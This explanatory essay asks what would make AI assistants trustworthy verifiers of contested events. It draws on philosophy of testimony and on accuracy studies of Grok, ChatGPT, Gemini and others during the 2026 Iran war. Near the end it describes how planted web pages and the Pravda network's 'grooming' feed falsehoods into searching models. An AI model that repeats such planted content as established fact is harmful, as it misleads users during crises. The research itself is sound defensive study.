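# What would make an AI assistant a trustworthy verifier of contested events

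## What is a trustworthy verifier, and why does it take an institution?

An AI assistant is a conversational system built on a large language model, a program trained on a vast body of text to produce more text. Most assistants can also search the web, and people use them to check whether reported events really happened. For example, an hour after an explosion, someone sees a video of a burning building and asks an assistant whether it is real. The event is still contested at that point, meaning that people dispute whether it occurred, what caused it or who was behind it. The assistant replies with a verdict, which may be that the claim is true, false, misleading or not yet established. Whether the person should rely on that verdict depends on the model and the arrangements around it.

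One such exchange followed a strike on a girls' primary school in Minab, in southern Iran, on 28 February 2026, the first day of the US and Israeli war with Iran. Footage of the damaged building spread on X, where a user asked Grok, xAI's assistant on the platform, for the footage's exact time and location. In *Iran, Pakistan, Kabul?*, an article for the Indian fact-checking site BOOM, Chandra (2026) traced the replies. Within 24 hours, Grok had given different users three incompatible answers about the same footage, all with equal confidence. It identified thescene as a 2014 Taliban attack on a school in Peshawar, Pakistan, a 2021 Islamic State attack on a school in Kabul, and the Minab strike, which was correct.

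### Verifying and looking up

The date of the Peshawar attack, 16 December 2014, is settled. Many separate records give it, hardly anyone gains by falsifying it, and it won't change, so anyone looking it up needs only one decent record. Verification is the harder job of working out what one can responsibly say about a claim, and how firmly, from the evidence available at the time. For a video, this means finding out where and when someone filmed it, whether anyone has altered or generated it, and whether it shows what the caption describes.

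Evidence about the strike in Minab emerged gradually. On the day of the strike, the investigative reporter Nilo Tabrizy matched the building in the video to map coordinates in the city. This established the location but not who had fired. The reported death toll kept changing. An early post on X reported 51 children killed, and Iran later gave a total of at least 153 dead.

The parties making statements all had something to lose. Iran blamed the United States and Israel. The US military's Central Command said it was looking into it, and Israel's military said it was "not aware" of any operations there. President Trump then blamed Iran. Ramirez Uribe and Tuquero (2026), of the American fact-checking site PolitiFact, contrasted his claim with open-source evidence that a Tomahawk missile had hit the area. Of the countries at war, only the United States had Tomahawks. On 11 March The New York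 Times (2026) reported that a military investigation had preliminarily found the United States responsible, and that outdated targeting data may have been the cause. The administration was still denying responsibility a day later, according to DW's *Evidence points to US role in deadly Iran school attack* (2026).

So on 28 February, the best answer to "who hit the school?" was that nobody had established it yet. By mid-March there was more evidence, and the best answer was "the United States, probably by mistake". An assistant that gave the March answer in February would only have been making a good guess.

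### How an assistant produces an answer

Developers first train the model on enormous quantities of text, adjusting it repeatedly until it predicts well which word is likely to come next. Further training then teaches it to answer questions. The trained model contains a great deal of true information, but nothing from after its training cutoff, the date at which the training data stops. A model with a cutoff in 2025 has information about Peshawar and Kabul, but none about the Minab strike.

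The assistant fills the gap through retrieval, which means that it turns the question into a search, fetches documents and gives them to the model. For Grok, these include posts on X as well as news pages. The model then writes its answer from a mix of the question, the documents and its training. *Grok spreads Iran misinformation after Musk backs it for fact-checking*, from the Irish public broadcaster RTÉ, points out that such a model has no built-in way to assess whether its output is accurate. Developers can have the assistant search again or test its own draft, but the basic process of searching and then writing does not include verification.

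Good documents alone do not supply that step. In June 2025, during an earlier war between Israel and Iran, users asked Grok about an AI-generated video of buildings collapsing in Tel Aviv. DFRLab's *Grok struggles with fact-checking amid Israel-Iran war* (2025) describes how Grok repeatedly answered that the video appeared to be real, and based this on live coverage from CBS News, Newsweek and CNN. Accurate news that a city was attacked is weak evidence that any particular clip of it is real.

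### Trust and trustworthiness

An AI assistant is trustworthy if it is competent, honest and reliable at a given task, whether or not anyone trusts it. Surveys can measure how much people trust AI assistants, but the philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for two decades that trust, an attitude people give or withhold, is the wrong thing to measure. In *What would it really take to 'rebuild trust'?*, she said that more trust is not a sensible aim in itself, and that the proper aim is "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust".

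People often misplace both their trust and their distrust. O'Neill's 2009 lecture *What makes a Good Auditor?* gives the examples of professionals who handed billions to the fraudster Bernard Madoff and parents who refused the measles vaccine and exposed their children to the disease. Nor can anyone infer trustworthiness from popularity. O'Neill remarks that 50,000 people who buy a biscuit can be wrong about it. The many millions of people who use an assistant can be wrong about it too.

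O'Neill's three tests also apply to an assistant, though the test of honesty needs adjusting. Competence is getting verdicts right. Reliability is doing so every time and for every user, and this is the test Grok failed most plainly over Minab. Honesty is harder to apply because O'Neill ties dishonesty to an intention to mislead, and it is unclear what intentions software has. The test can instead be whether the assistant represents the evidence faithfully, including how limited it is, and whether it claims to have made checks that it didn't make.

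In daily life, people judge who is trustworthy through repeated dealings, learning, for example, which neighbour exaggerates. That method fails with strangers, opaque institutions and arcane subjects, so O'Neill concludes that complex societies have to find or construct indirect ways of judging trustworthiness. Two earlier papers in the theory of knowledge help to show what those ways might be.

### Relying on what others know

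Hardwig's *Epistemic Dependence* (1985) starts from the fact that people can check very little of what they believe. He believes that smoking causes lung cancer and that relativity physics is correct, but he has gathered the evidence for neither. He argues that such beliefs can still be rational. If person A has evidence for a claim, person B can have good reasons to believe that A has good reasons, namely that A has carried out the necessary inquiry. This holds even though B has no evidence for the claim, may be unable to collect it, and might not understand it if A explained it. Someone who insisted on thinking everything through alone would end up with cruder and less tested beliefs. B can check up on A, but mostly by asking other experts, which only lengthens the chain of dependence.

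Hardwig adds that the chain must end with someone who holds the evidence, a condition that matters a good deal for assistants. A person who accepted that the video came from Minab because Tabrizy had located the building was relying on a sound chain. Grok's Peshawar answer implied an inquiry that nobody had made, so anyone who accepted it was relying on an unsound one. The two chains look much alike to a user.

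They look even more alike when the informants disagree. In September 2026 an altered photograph from a White House dinner for Xi Jinping circulated online. According to IBTimes UK's *Elon Musk's Grok Chatbot Defends a Fake State Dinner Photo as Real* (2026), Grok repeatedly called it authentic, ChatGPT and Gemini rejected it, and Copilot cited insufficient evidence. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, analysed just this predicament, in which a novice faces rival experts and cannot use any knowledge of the subject to choose between them. He lists five kinds of evidence the novice might have:

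- the arguments each expert gives
- the agreement of further experts
- appraisals by "meta-experts", which include formal credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their track records

Someone using an assistant always has the first of these, the reasons it gives, and anyone can check some of them. When a user pressed Grok for proof of the Peshawar answer, it supplied a link to a 2014 NBC News broadcast, and a viewer could see that the pictures looked nothing like the video. Most people can't assess other reasons, such as a claim that the smoke and debris match. Goldman says a novice may also learn something from how well an expert handles objections, but he warns that quickness and smoothness are poor guides, since practised debaters have both. An assistant is quick and smooth whether it is right or wrong. Grok answered the objection about the NBC link by listing details that it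 said "all match exactly".

Agreement is easy to obtain, too: the user can put the question to a second assistant. How much this is worth depends on independence, and Goldman works out why. Let H be the claim and let X and Y be two sources who both assert it. On hearing X, a listener should multiply the odds on H by

P(X asserts H | H is true) / P(X asserts H | H is false).

Hearing Y as well multiplies the odds again, by

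P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is true) / P(Y asserts H | X asserts H, and H is false).

If Y repeats whatever X says, both terms in the second ratio equal 1 and the listener learns nothing more from Y. The ratio is still 1 if Y follows X only 80 or 40 per cent of the time, as long as the rate is the same for true claims and false ones. Suppose X asserts nine in ten true claims and three in ten false ones. Hearing X then triples the odds that a claim is true. A second source of equal quality that reached its view separately triples them again, to nine times the starting odds, whereas a thousand reposts of X leave them at three times the starting odds. O'Neill (2002) makes the same point in *Without Trust We Cannot Stand* when she says that reading extra copies of a newspaper adds no credibility.

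When two assistants agree, they may have retrieved the same posts or learned from much the same text, and a user cannot tell which. They can also agree and be wrong. In a trial by the British fact-checking charity Full Fact (2026), Grok, ChatGPT and one Gemini model all accepted a fake picture of a broken window on a Ryanair plane as real.

Meta-experts, who assess other experts, are scarcer. Doctors are licensed and hospitals are inspected, but Full Fact noted in August 2026 that there was no independent, public-interest mechanism for systematically evaluating the accuracy of these AI services.

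Interests are easier to find out. Goldman cites a study in which 38 per cent of nonprofit-funded reports on new cancer drugs reached unfavourable conclusions, against 5 per cent of those with pharmaceutical funding. Anyone can find out that Elon Musk owns X, and RTÉ reported that on 5 March he urged users to fact-check posts with Grok. But every provider wants people to use its product, so this interest does little to distinguish one assistant from another, and knowing a provider's interests does not show whether they have biased a particular answer.

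That leaves track records, which Goldman thinks may be the novice's best evidence. He points out that a novice who can't judge an expert's answer when it is given may be able to check it later. In 2000, only an astronomer could say whether an eclipse would be visible from Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to tell. Novices can therefore recognize an expert whose predictions are repeatedly right. This method suits contested events fairly well, because many are settled within days or weeks, and a verdict from the first hour can then be marked right or wrong.

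Someone has to check the assistants' answers, but a single user sees only a handful of them, other people's conversations are mostly private, and developers keep replacing the models. From February 2026, Full Fact put neutrally worded questions to several assistants just before publishing its own fact checks, and in five months it logged 39 major errors. OpenAI and Google objected that the charity had used a developer channel that does not reflect what ordinary users get. Google added that the models were out of date and that its consumer site debunked the same claims on a retest. The objection is partly fair, but it also means the track record may not apply to the product on a user's phone, and Full Fact says it cannot tell which versions people are using.

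### What stands in for checking

The user, then, has three of Goldman's five kinds of evidence: arguments they can partly assess, agreement of unknown weight and a rough idea of interests. The other two, appraisals and track records, exist only if someone else produces them. People who cannot check competence themselves have to rely on arrangements that make errors visible to everyone and ensure they have bad consequences for whoever is responsible. O'Neill describes accountability in similar terms, as giving people a reason to perform well, by identifying and penalising failure, and giving outsiders evidence for deciding whether to trust them.

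For an assistant, these arrangements fall into three groups. Sourcing transparency lets the user trace a verdict to its sources and see whether they lead back to someone who holds the evidence. Error correction means publicly acknowledging a wrong verdict and issuing a correct one, which ideally reaches the people who read the first. Accountability means that outsiders test the assistant and that a person or organisation bears some consequence when it fails.

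People can judge a weather forecast without an institution by waiting a day, but they act on a verdict about a bombing or an arrest before the truth is known. They share the video or accuse someone, and they may never learn whether the verdict was right. Those who do learn have only one result, which doesn't help the next person unless somebody collects it. Collecting results, keeping sources open and issuing corrections is ongoing work that needs staff and rules. The penalty for failure also has to fall on someone with something to lose, which rules out the model because it has no reputation or money of its own.

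O'Neill argues that many systems of accountability neither improve conduct nor help the public judge it. For example, hospitals collect signatures on consent forms that patients cannot understand, and league tables treat all exam passes as equal. Forty links under an assistant's answer can fail in the same way as the consent forms. A feature in any of the three families is useful only if it improves the verdicts or helps ordinary users judge them.

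### Good enough, or better than the alternative

People who argue about whether to rely on assistants often apply different standards. An assistant meets the absolute standard if its verdicts are good enough for the use someone will make of them, and the comparative standard if they are better than whatever that person would otherwise have used. Goldman's definition of an expert includes both. Expertise is largely a matter of holding more truths and fewer falsehoods than most people do, but it also requires a minimum, because someone who slightly outdoes a badly misinformed crowd is still no expert. Hardwig relies on the comparative standard, arguing that a layperson who picks the lesser of two experts still does better than by judging alone.

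Full Fact applies the absolute standard when it concludes that assistants are not a foolproof way to check claims. That conclusion is compatible with the findings of *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026), which reports on a test by the American broadcaster NPR and the ratings company NewsGuard and uses the comparative standard. In the test, assistants mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to pass them on uncritically, although the AI summaries above search results did worse.

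How an assistant compares with the alternative depends heavily on the situation. In the Minab case, a user who simply believed the post would have had the right place and date, which is more than Grok's first two answers offered. Sometimes the alternative is to wait. Waiting does almost no harm when someone is deciding whether to share a video, so a verdict has to be very good to be worth acting on. Someone who lives two streets from the reported explosion and is deciding whether to leave may reasonably act on a less reliable one.

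## How accurate are AI assistants about events that are still unfolding?

*Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (Suzgun, Shen and colleagues, 2026) found that the best of six AI assistants correctly answered 96 per cent of questions about the day's news. *Chatbots Struggle With News Accuracy, Sourcing Ahead of Midterms* (Bloomberg Government, May 2026) reported that four assistants failed on 90 per cent of questions about elections in a test by the evaluation company Forum AI. Both results can be true, because the testers asked different questions and defined failure differently. Someone trying to verify a video of a burning building needs to know which test, if any, resembles their question.

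### Questions about the day's news

Suzgun and colleagues ran their test on 14 consecutive days in February 2026. Each day they collected the top articles from six regional BBC services, which publish in English, French, Arabic, Hindi, Russian and Turkish, and had a language model write 25 questions about each service's stories. The questions were about details such as figures, dates and places, including the host city for the second round of US-brokered peace talks between Ukraine and Russia. Each question had five possible answers, four of them plausible but wrong.

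Six models from four companies answered all 2,100 questions with web search switched on. Google's Gemini 3 Flash got the most right (95.6 per cent), followed by xAI's Grok 4 (95.0), Google's Gemini 3 Pro (93.7), Anthropic's Claude 4.5 Sonnet (90.4) and OpenAI's GPT-5 (85.0). GPT-4o mini, an older and smaller OpenAI model, got 69.0 per cent. At those rates, Gemini 3 Flash would make an error about once in 22 questions, and GPT-5 about once in seven.

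These are good scores. In 2022 the best systems got about 60 per cent on RealTimeQA, a similar test based on weekly news quizzes, and by 2024 they had reached the low 80s. A good assistant can now usually provide a detail that a newsroom published a few hours ago.

Ordinary users don't supply five answers to choose from. Suzgun and colleagues repeated the test on one day in April, with and without the options. Average accuracy fell from 86.9 per cent to about 71 per cent when the models had to write their own answers. Of the six models, Gemini 3 Pro lost the least accuracy (11 percentage points) and GPT-4o mini lost the most (22). The ranking stayed the same. Three language models marked the answers, including Gemini 3 Pro, which was also being tested. All three agreed on 95 per cent of the answers, but no human marked a sample to check them. The team expects accuracy in real conversations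 to be no better, since people ask vaguer questions and rarely state the date.

Much of the accuracy comes from web search. On the US and Canadian questions, the models scored between 89 and 97 per cent with search on and between 51 and 61 per cent with it off. Guessing would score 20 per cent. With search off, Grok 4's errors rose from fewer than one to about 12 in each day's 25 questions.

Most of the errors that remained with search on also arose during retrieval. Three language models sorted the 1,497 wrong answers by cause. They attributed 39 per cent to finding nothing sufficiently relevant, 33 per cent to finding a source on the same subject that gave different details, and only 3 per cent to misreading the right source. These labels are rough, since all three models agreed on just over half of the answers.

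Every model did worst in Hindi, where average accuracy was 79 per cent, against 89 to 91 per cent for the other five services. Stanford HAI's *Reading Today's Headlines Through AI* (2026), a summary by two members of the team, leaves out the weak GPT-4o mini and still finds error rates of about 16 per cent in Hindi and 5 to 8 per cent elsewhere. In one case, BBC Hindi had reported that Indians make up 7 per cent of the world's merchant seafarers, but an assistant answered 10 per cent after finding an English-language industry site that put the share at 10 to 12 per cent.

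Language may not account for the whole gap. BBC Hindi carries more local, transport and education news, on which the models do worse everywhere, although Hindi still trailed when the team compared education stories alone. The team also sent all its queries from servers in the United States, which may have moved English pages up the search results.

The answer about seafarers counted as an error because it differed from the BBC article, even though the figure of 10 to 12 per cent is widely cited. Marking answers this way does no harm when the question is which city is hosting peace talks, but it works less well for a contested event, where the figures may still be changing, as the death toll in Minab was, and nobody can yet confirm any of them. BBC journalists had already established and published the answer to every question, so the test measures how well assistants look up answers more than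 how well they verify them.

### Questions with a false premise

A false premise is an untrue assumption built into a question, and people who have just read a misleading post are likely to ask questions that contain one. To test the effect, Suzgun and colleagues changed a detail in each of 100 questions about American and Canadian news and added a sixth option, "Insufficient information to answer". One question concerned an avalanche near Lake Tahoe. The BBC article described the nine people who died as six friends and three mountain guides. The altered question was about the make-up of the six survivors, but the options included the description of the nine dead.

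The team asked four of the models these questions. All four had scored between 88 and 96 per cent on ordinary questions from the same service and the same days.

| Model | Chose the correct answer | Flagged the false premise |
|---|---|---|
| Grok 4 | 70% | 59% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 55% | 80% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 46% | 78% |
| GPT-5 | 19% | 36% |

Guessing among six options would score about 17 per cent, so GPT-5 did barely better than chance. Claude identified most of the false premises but often picked a wrong option. Grok often reached the right answer without pointing out the false premise.

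The remark may be more useful to a user than the right option, because someone who learns that the description fits the dead and not the survivors has found out what they most needed to know. Gemini and Claude did better by this measure than by their scores for correct answers. But the researchers looked for these remarks in the models' reasoning, which a user may never read, so the warning helps only if it also appears in the reply.

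Suzgun and colleagues caution against treating the scores as everyday error rates, because the sample was small and in English and the questions were deliberately misleading. But questions about contested events often contain assumptions too. Someone who asks which Iranian missile hit the school in Minab has already assumed an answer to the main question, which is who hit it.

### Falsehoods that someone has already exposed

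Other testers start from false claims in circulation and see whether assistants repeat them. In August 2026, NPR and NewsGuard put 30 questions about 15 state-backed falsehoods to six assistants, to search engines and to the AI summaries that appear above search results. The assistants debunked the falsehoods roughly three-quarters of the time and did better than the search engines.

This is the best evidence so far that assistants can meet the comparative standard. Many people who don't ask an assistant will search for the same words and skim the first results, and on these claims they would have done worse. But a quarter of the assistants' answers didn't include a debunking, which is a lot by the absolute standard.

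Another NewsGuard test from the same month shows that the type of failure matters too. Lin and Blachez (2026), in *As Chinese AI Models Gain Popularity in the West, Their Chatbots Fail*, reported that ten Western assistants failed to debunk pro-China falsehoods 24 per cent of the time, and seven Chinese assistants 53 per cent of the time. The gap arose mainly because the Chinese assistants often declined to answer on subjects that Beijing considers sensitive. A user who gets no verdict is left uninformed rather than misled, so a single failure rate that combines refusals with endorsements of the falsehood does not show how often assistants spread false claims.

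Tests of this design are also limited because every claim in them is false. An assistant that answered "false" to everything would get full marks but would be useless to anyone asking about a real attack. The testers can also use only claims that somebody has already shown to be false, so the assistant can often find a debunking online, which is usually not possible in the first hour after an explosion.

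### Answers marked by journalists

Journalists from 22 public broadcasters used a much broader idea of failure in *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), a study led by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an alliance of public broadcasters. Between 24 May and 10 June 2025, the broadcasters put 30 shared questions, in 14 languages, to the free consumer versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity. The questions came from real searches by their audiences, such as "How did Trump calculate the tariffs?" Each prompt began by asking the assistant to use the broadcaster's own reporting where possible.

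The journalists then marked 2,709 answers without knowing which assistant had written them. They looked for problems of five kinds:

- inaccurate facts or quotations
- claims that the cited sources did not support, or missing sources
- opinion presented as fact
- a slant that the assistant had added to its source
- too little context for a non-expert to understand the answer

The journalists counted an inaccuracy as "significant" if it could materially mislead a reader, and they applied similar thresholds to the other problems. They found at least one significant issue in 45 per cent of answers and an issue of some size in 81 per cent. Sourcing was the most common problem, at 31 per cent, followed by accuracy at 20 per cent and context at 14 per cent.

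DW's *AI chatbots fail at accurate news, major study reveals* (2025) overstates the result when it says that assistants misrepresented news content 45 per cent of the time. An answer could count towards the 45 per cent for omitting its links, even if every fact was right. Gemini also raises the total. It had a significant issue of some kind in 76 per cent of its answers, including significant sourcing problems in 72 per cent, while the other three assistants had rates of 30 to 37 per cent, averaging about 34. On accuracy alone, the four were similar, with significant problems in 18 to 22 per cent of answers.

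A material inaccuracy in one answer in five is still a poor result for questions that were not designed to mislead the assistants. Many errors came from treating old news as current. At the end of May 2025, ChatGPT, Copilot and Gemini each told a broadcaster that Francis was the Pope, although he had died in April and Leo XIV had succeeded him. Copilot gave the date of Francis's death in the same answer. When the Portuguese broadcaster RTP asked who had won the legislative elections, Copilot described the 2024 elections and missed those held a month earlier. DW's journalists found accuracy problems in 29 per cent of answers to their questions. In one, an assistant named Olaf Scholz as German chancellor a month after Friedrich Merz had replaced him.

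Results also varied widely by question. Excluding sourcing problems, journalists found significant issues in 47 per cent of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake, but in only 9 per cent of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll had changed repeatedly during the coverage, and the assistants mixed reports from different dates. But few of the stories were still developing by the time of the test. The broadcasters had to agree on their questions well in advance, and the EBU acknowledges that this left out many of the rapidly developing stories on which assistants are known to struggle.

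The journalists who marked the answers had an interest in the outcome, because public broadcasters compete with assistants for audiences and the EBU was pressing regulators to act. The test's design limited the effect of that interest. The journalists did not know which assistant had written each answer, and they judged it by the facts on the day it was given. Broadcasters that normally block AI companies from reading their sites also lifted the blocks for the test.

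There are signs of improvement. When the BBC assessed answers to its own questions from December 2024, it found significant issues in 51 per cent of them. In the 2025 round that share fell to 37 per cent, although the testers had switched from paid to free versions of three of the four assistants. Significant accuracy problems fell less, from 31 to 25 per cent. The samples were small, at 362 and 237 answers. There seems to have been no second international round. When the EBU called for enforceable accountability from AI companies at a United Nations side event in July 2026, it was still using the figures from October 2025, according to Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026).

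### Grok in two wars

The best evidence of how accurate AI assistants are in the hours before anyone has established the facts comes from X, where Grok's replies are public. DFRLab collected Grok's posts from 12 to 15 June 2025, at the start of that year's war between Israel and Iran, and used a language model to identify nearly 130,000 about the conflict. DFRLab then looked closely at a few viral claims.

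An AI-generated video of a wrecked airport, supposedly Ben Gurion in Tel Aviv, reached 6.8 million views. Users tagged Grok under the post 353 times and it replied 312 times. Before X displayed a correction, 31 per cent of Grok's replies said the video showed damage at the Tel Aviv airport. Others denied it, sometimes within the same minute, and some placed the scene in Beirut, Gaza or Tehran. Grok also told users that the video contained the words "Gaza" or "Beirut Airport", though its only text was "Tel Aviv" in Arabic.

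The correction was a community note, which X users write and rate. It was visible by 2:39 p.m. US Eastern time, and Grok was citing it a minute later. Grok went on to use the note 67 times as evidence that the video was inauthentic, though some replies still called the footage real.

Grok did better with a rumour that the Iranian general Esmail Qaani was an Israeli asset and safe in Israel. DFRLab examined more than 170 of Grok's replies about it, and in all of them Grok said it could not verify the claim. Grok was therefore able to give a cautious answer consistently. The researchers chose these cases because they had attracted attention, and the 31 per cent figure comes from one video, so it cannot be used to estimate Grok's overall error rate.

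ASL19's *Fact-Checking in the Age of AI*, a study from the 2026 war, has the opposite bias. It counts the Grok replies that named Factnameh, ASL19's Persian-language fact-checking service. There were three on 27 February, the day before the war began, then 147 on 28 February and 214 on 1 March. By the ceasefire on 8 April the total was 560, in 17 languages. The main subject of these replies was the strike on the school in Minab. Factnameh had started checking the footage within hours and traced key clips to the school. So in the same few days, some Grok replies placed the pictures in Peshawar or Kabul, while others referred users to people who had shown that they came from Minab.

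Replies that name a professional fact-checker are probably among Grok's best, and ASL19 has an obvious interest in showing that assistants use its work, so its count doesn't give an accuracy rate either. But both studies are consistent with Grok doing better once a person has checked the claim and published the result where Grok can find it. If so, an assistant's accuracy on a contested event depends on how far human checking has progressed when the question is asked.

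### Why the results differ

The evidence conflicts most about Grok. Grok 4 scored 95 per cent in a test that ended on 22 February 2026, but six days later Grok on X gave three incompatible locations for the footage from Minab.

This is partly because the BBC had already published the answers to the test questions, while journalists were still working out what had happened in Minab. The test also used only text, so a high score is little evidence that an assistant can recognise where someone filmed a clip, or whether anyone filmed it at all. The main EBU comparison used written questions too, so neither study directly tested the task facing the user with the video.

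People were also using a different product from the one Suzgun and colleagues tested. The researchers queried the models through the interface that companies offer to software developers, stated the date in every question and asked for sources. Grok on X answers short questions in a public thread, under a post that already makes a claim. Outsiders can't tell how much each difference contributed, or whether the two products ran the same version of the model. OpenAI and Google objected to Full Fact's trial, which also used a developer interface, and their objection applies equally to the good scores from February.

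The studies disagree partly because they define failure differently. The EBU's journalists found significant inaccuracies in 20 per cent of answers, and most of the rest of the EBU's 45 per cent failure rate concerns sources and context. The five stronger models that Suzgun and colleagues tested got 4 to 15 per cent of multiple-choice questions wrong, but about 29 per cent when the options were removed. The questions and models differed, so these figures don't form a ranking, but 20 and 29 per cent are much closer than 45 per cent and 4 to 15 per cent. Similarly, nearly 36 per cent of the election answers in Forum AI's study contained a factual error, and its 90 per cent failure rate also includes answers that failed for bias or for their choice of sources.

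Accuracy also depends on the model version. GPT-5 beat GPT-4o mini by 16 percentage points on the same questions, and the free ChatGPT in the EBU study ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI had replaced as the default before the results came out. In April 2026, Suzgun and colleagues used Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.4 to mark answers from older Claude and GPT models. Published scores are therefore partly out of date, and they usually understate how well current models answer written questions with settled answers. But newer models are not always better at resisting falsehoods. In NewsGuard's *AI False Information Rate Nearly Doubles in One Year* (2025), ten leading assistants repeated false claims about the news 35 per cent of the time in August 2025, up from 18 per cent a year earlier.

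### How far to believe a "true" verdict

How often a user should believe a verdict depends on how many of the claims people ask about are true, as well as on the assistant's accuracy, so even a perfect measurement of accuracy would not be enough to settle it. Suppose an assistant correctly judges 90 per cent of true claims and 90 per cent of false claims, and people ask it about 100 claims.

| | 50 of 100 claims are true | 20 of 100 claims are true |
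|---|---|---|
| True claims it calls true | 45 | 18 |
| False claims it calls true | 5 | 8 |
| "True" verdicts that are right | 45 of 50 (90%) | 18 of 26 (69%) |

The assistant is equally good in both columns. In the right-hand column it simply meets more false claims, so its mistakes about them make up a larger share of everything it calls true. In general, if p is the share of claims that are true, a is the share of true claims that the assistant calls true, and b is the share of false claims that it calls true, then

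share of "true" verdicts that are right = ap / (ap + b(1 − p)).

Goldman's ratio for weighing a source gives the same result. The assistant is nine times as likely to say "true" of a true claim as of a false one, so a "true" verdict multiplies the odds that the claim is true by nine. Odds of 1 to 4 become 9 to 4, or a 69 per cent chance. A "false" verdict becomes more reliable when fewer claims are true. If 20 of 100 claims are true, the assistant calls 74 false and is right about 72 of those, or 97 per cent.

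Rumours in a crisis probably resemble the right-hand column. People ask an assistant about news they doubt rather than a random sample of it, and nearly half of Grok's posts about the June 2025 war concerned misinformation and verification. Wars also bring a lot of old footage with new captions and AI-generated scenes, which cost almost nothing to produce. Popular fakes then attract repeated questions, as the airport video did with its 353 requests. Meanwhile, people stop asking about some true claims because news organisations soon confirm them.

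Nobody has measured the real share of claims that are true, and the fifth is only an illustration. The share can also mislead in a particular case. The footage from Minab was genuine, but many people doubted it because other posts falsely described it as old. A user who dismissed it by assuming that most war videos are fake would have been wrong. Users should start with the share of true claims, then adjust their judgment for specific evidence, such as a match between the building and a map.

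The 90 per cent figure is also an assumption, and none of these tests can measure it. Measuring it would take a set of true and false claims from the first hours of real events, and a count of how often the assistant accepted each kind. If a fifth of the claims were true, and an assistant accepted 90 per cent of those but also 31 per cent of the false ones, its "true" verdicts would be right only 42 per cent of the time. The 31 per cent comes from Grok's answers about the airport video before the community note.

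## Why do assistants go wrong when the news is new?

On 3 January 2026, US forces raided Caracas and captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. President Trump announced it that morning. Hours after the raid, WIRED asked several assistants about it. ChatGPT replied "That didn't happen" and added that the United States had not invaded Venezuela.

To answer a question about new events, an assistant decides whether to search, reads the results, interprets any attached picture, and writes a reply. The language of the question affects the whole process. An error at any step can spoil the answer, and the user usually can't tell where it happened.

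### Deciding whether to search

Perplexity's reply to WIRED was worse than ChatGPT's. It stated that no credible reporting supported the question's premise, that Maduro was still president "as of late 2025", and that claims to the contrary probably came from "misinformation or hypothetical scenarios". Someone who had just read accurate news would have concluded that it was a hoax.

WIRED blamed such answers on training cutoffs (September 2024 for its version of ChatGPT) and called them "expected behavior". The Tow Center, a journalism research group at Columbia University, disagreed in CJR's *AI Chatbots Can Search the Web—So Why Don't They?* (2026). On 5 January its researchers asked ChatGPT the same question, and it searched the web and answered correctly. OpenAI is unlikely to have retrained the model in two days. The Tow Center concluded that the problem was inconsistent decisions about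 when to search.

Assistants don't search for every question, because live search uses a lot of computing power and keeps people waiting. An automated routing system decides which tools the model should use, based on signals from the question and its context. Companies don't disclose how their routing works, but Perplexity told WIRED that its system had flagged the question as "likely fraud". CJR explains that this led the system to use less computing power on the answer.

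A single retest can't show how often routing fails, and OpenAI may have adjusted its system in the meantime. But larger tests have found the same weakness. In *Look It Up* (2025), models searched for 87.5 to 93.9 per cent of questions that required current information and answered the rest from memory. *Confident Fools or Careful Searchers?* (2026) suggests that the wording matters. GPT-5 mini and Grok 4 Fast searched for 98 to 99 per cent of questions with a time cue, such as a year or the word "recent", but for only 77 to 82 per cent of those without one. The researchers chose the list of cues after the test and describe it as crude. Still, "Have US forces captured Maduro?" contains no such cue, and people rarely add the date to a question about something that has just happened.

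The dispute over "expected behavior" is about who should prevent these errors. Treating them as expected requires users to know about training cutoffs and guess when an assistant is answering from memory. The Tow Center objects that users can't see or control the signals that determine when it does so. It argues that a product is defective if the company advertises live search but the assistant fails to use it on a simple question about current events. WIRED was right about the cutoffs, but the Tow Center has the better argument about responsibility, because the companies had already built the remedy, live search, and were advertising it.

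Newer models alone will not close the gap. *How Stale Is Your AI?* (Jozefiak, 2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol came out nearly five months after its training cutoff, and Gemini 3.1 Pro about 13 months after its own. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (2026) found, however, that the share of ChatGPT prompts that lead to a search has risen steadily on every topic. When the researchers gave several assistants the same 1,000 prompts, GPT searched for 14 per cent of them and Claude for 83 per cent. Many prompts need no search, so GPT's lower rate does not by itself show that it failed, but the size of the difference suggests that how readily an assistant searches depends heavily on how its developer has set it up.

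### What the search finds

Searching helps only if there is something reliable to find. A data void is a subject on which few reliable pages exist, so a search returns mostly unreliable ones. Breaking news often creates one, because people start searching at once while reporters need hours to establish anything. After the shooting at Sutherland Springs, Texas, in November 2017, false claims that left-wing groups were responsible appeared online before any official information, and people who searched for the town's name found those claims.

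Guerra, Jobe and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs*, point out that an assistant can make a data void harder to notice. Someone reading a page of search results may see that every link leads to a blog or a fringe forum, but an assistant turns the same links into a single fluent answer. The team planted one page of invented material about each of 56 poorly covered subjects and asked three assistants about them. The planted pages surfaced in 31 per cent of the answers, and breaking news was the most exposed kind of subject. Only about a quarter of the answers that drew on a planted page carried a warning. Asking in a sceptical tone made little difference.

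The 31 per cent is not an error rate for ordinary use, because the questions used the terms of the invented stories and an answer counted even if it cited the page with a warning. But the experiment shows that one page can be enough when nothing reliable competes with it. Similarly, Huo reports that Morgan Wack, who studies political persuasion at the University of Zurich, found in a working paper that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce.

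Some publishers may be trying to exploit this weakness. The Pravda network is a large group of Kremlin-linked websites that spread pro-Russian falsehoods. In March 2025 NewsGuard reported that assistants had repeated the network's claims in 33 per cent of answers. It argued that the sites were "grooming" language models by publishing falsehoods intended to end up in training data or search results.

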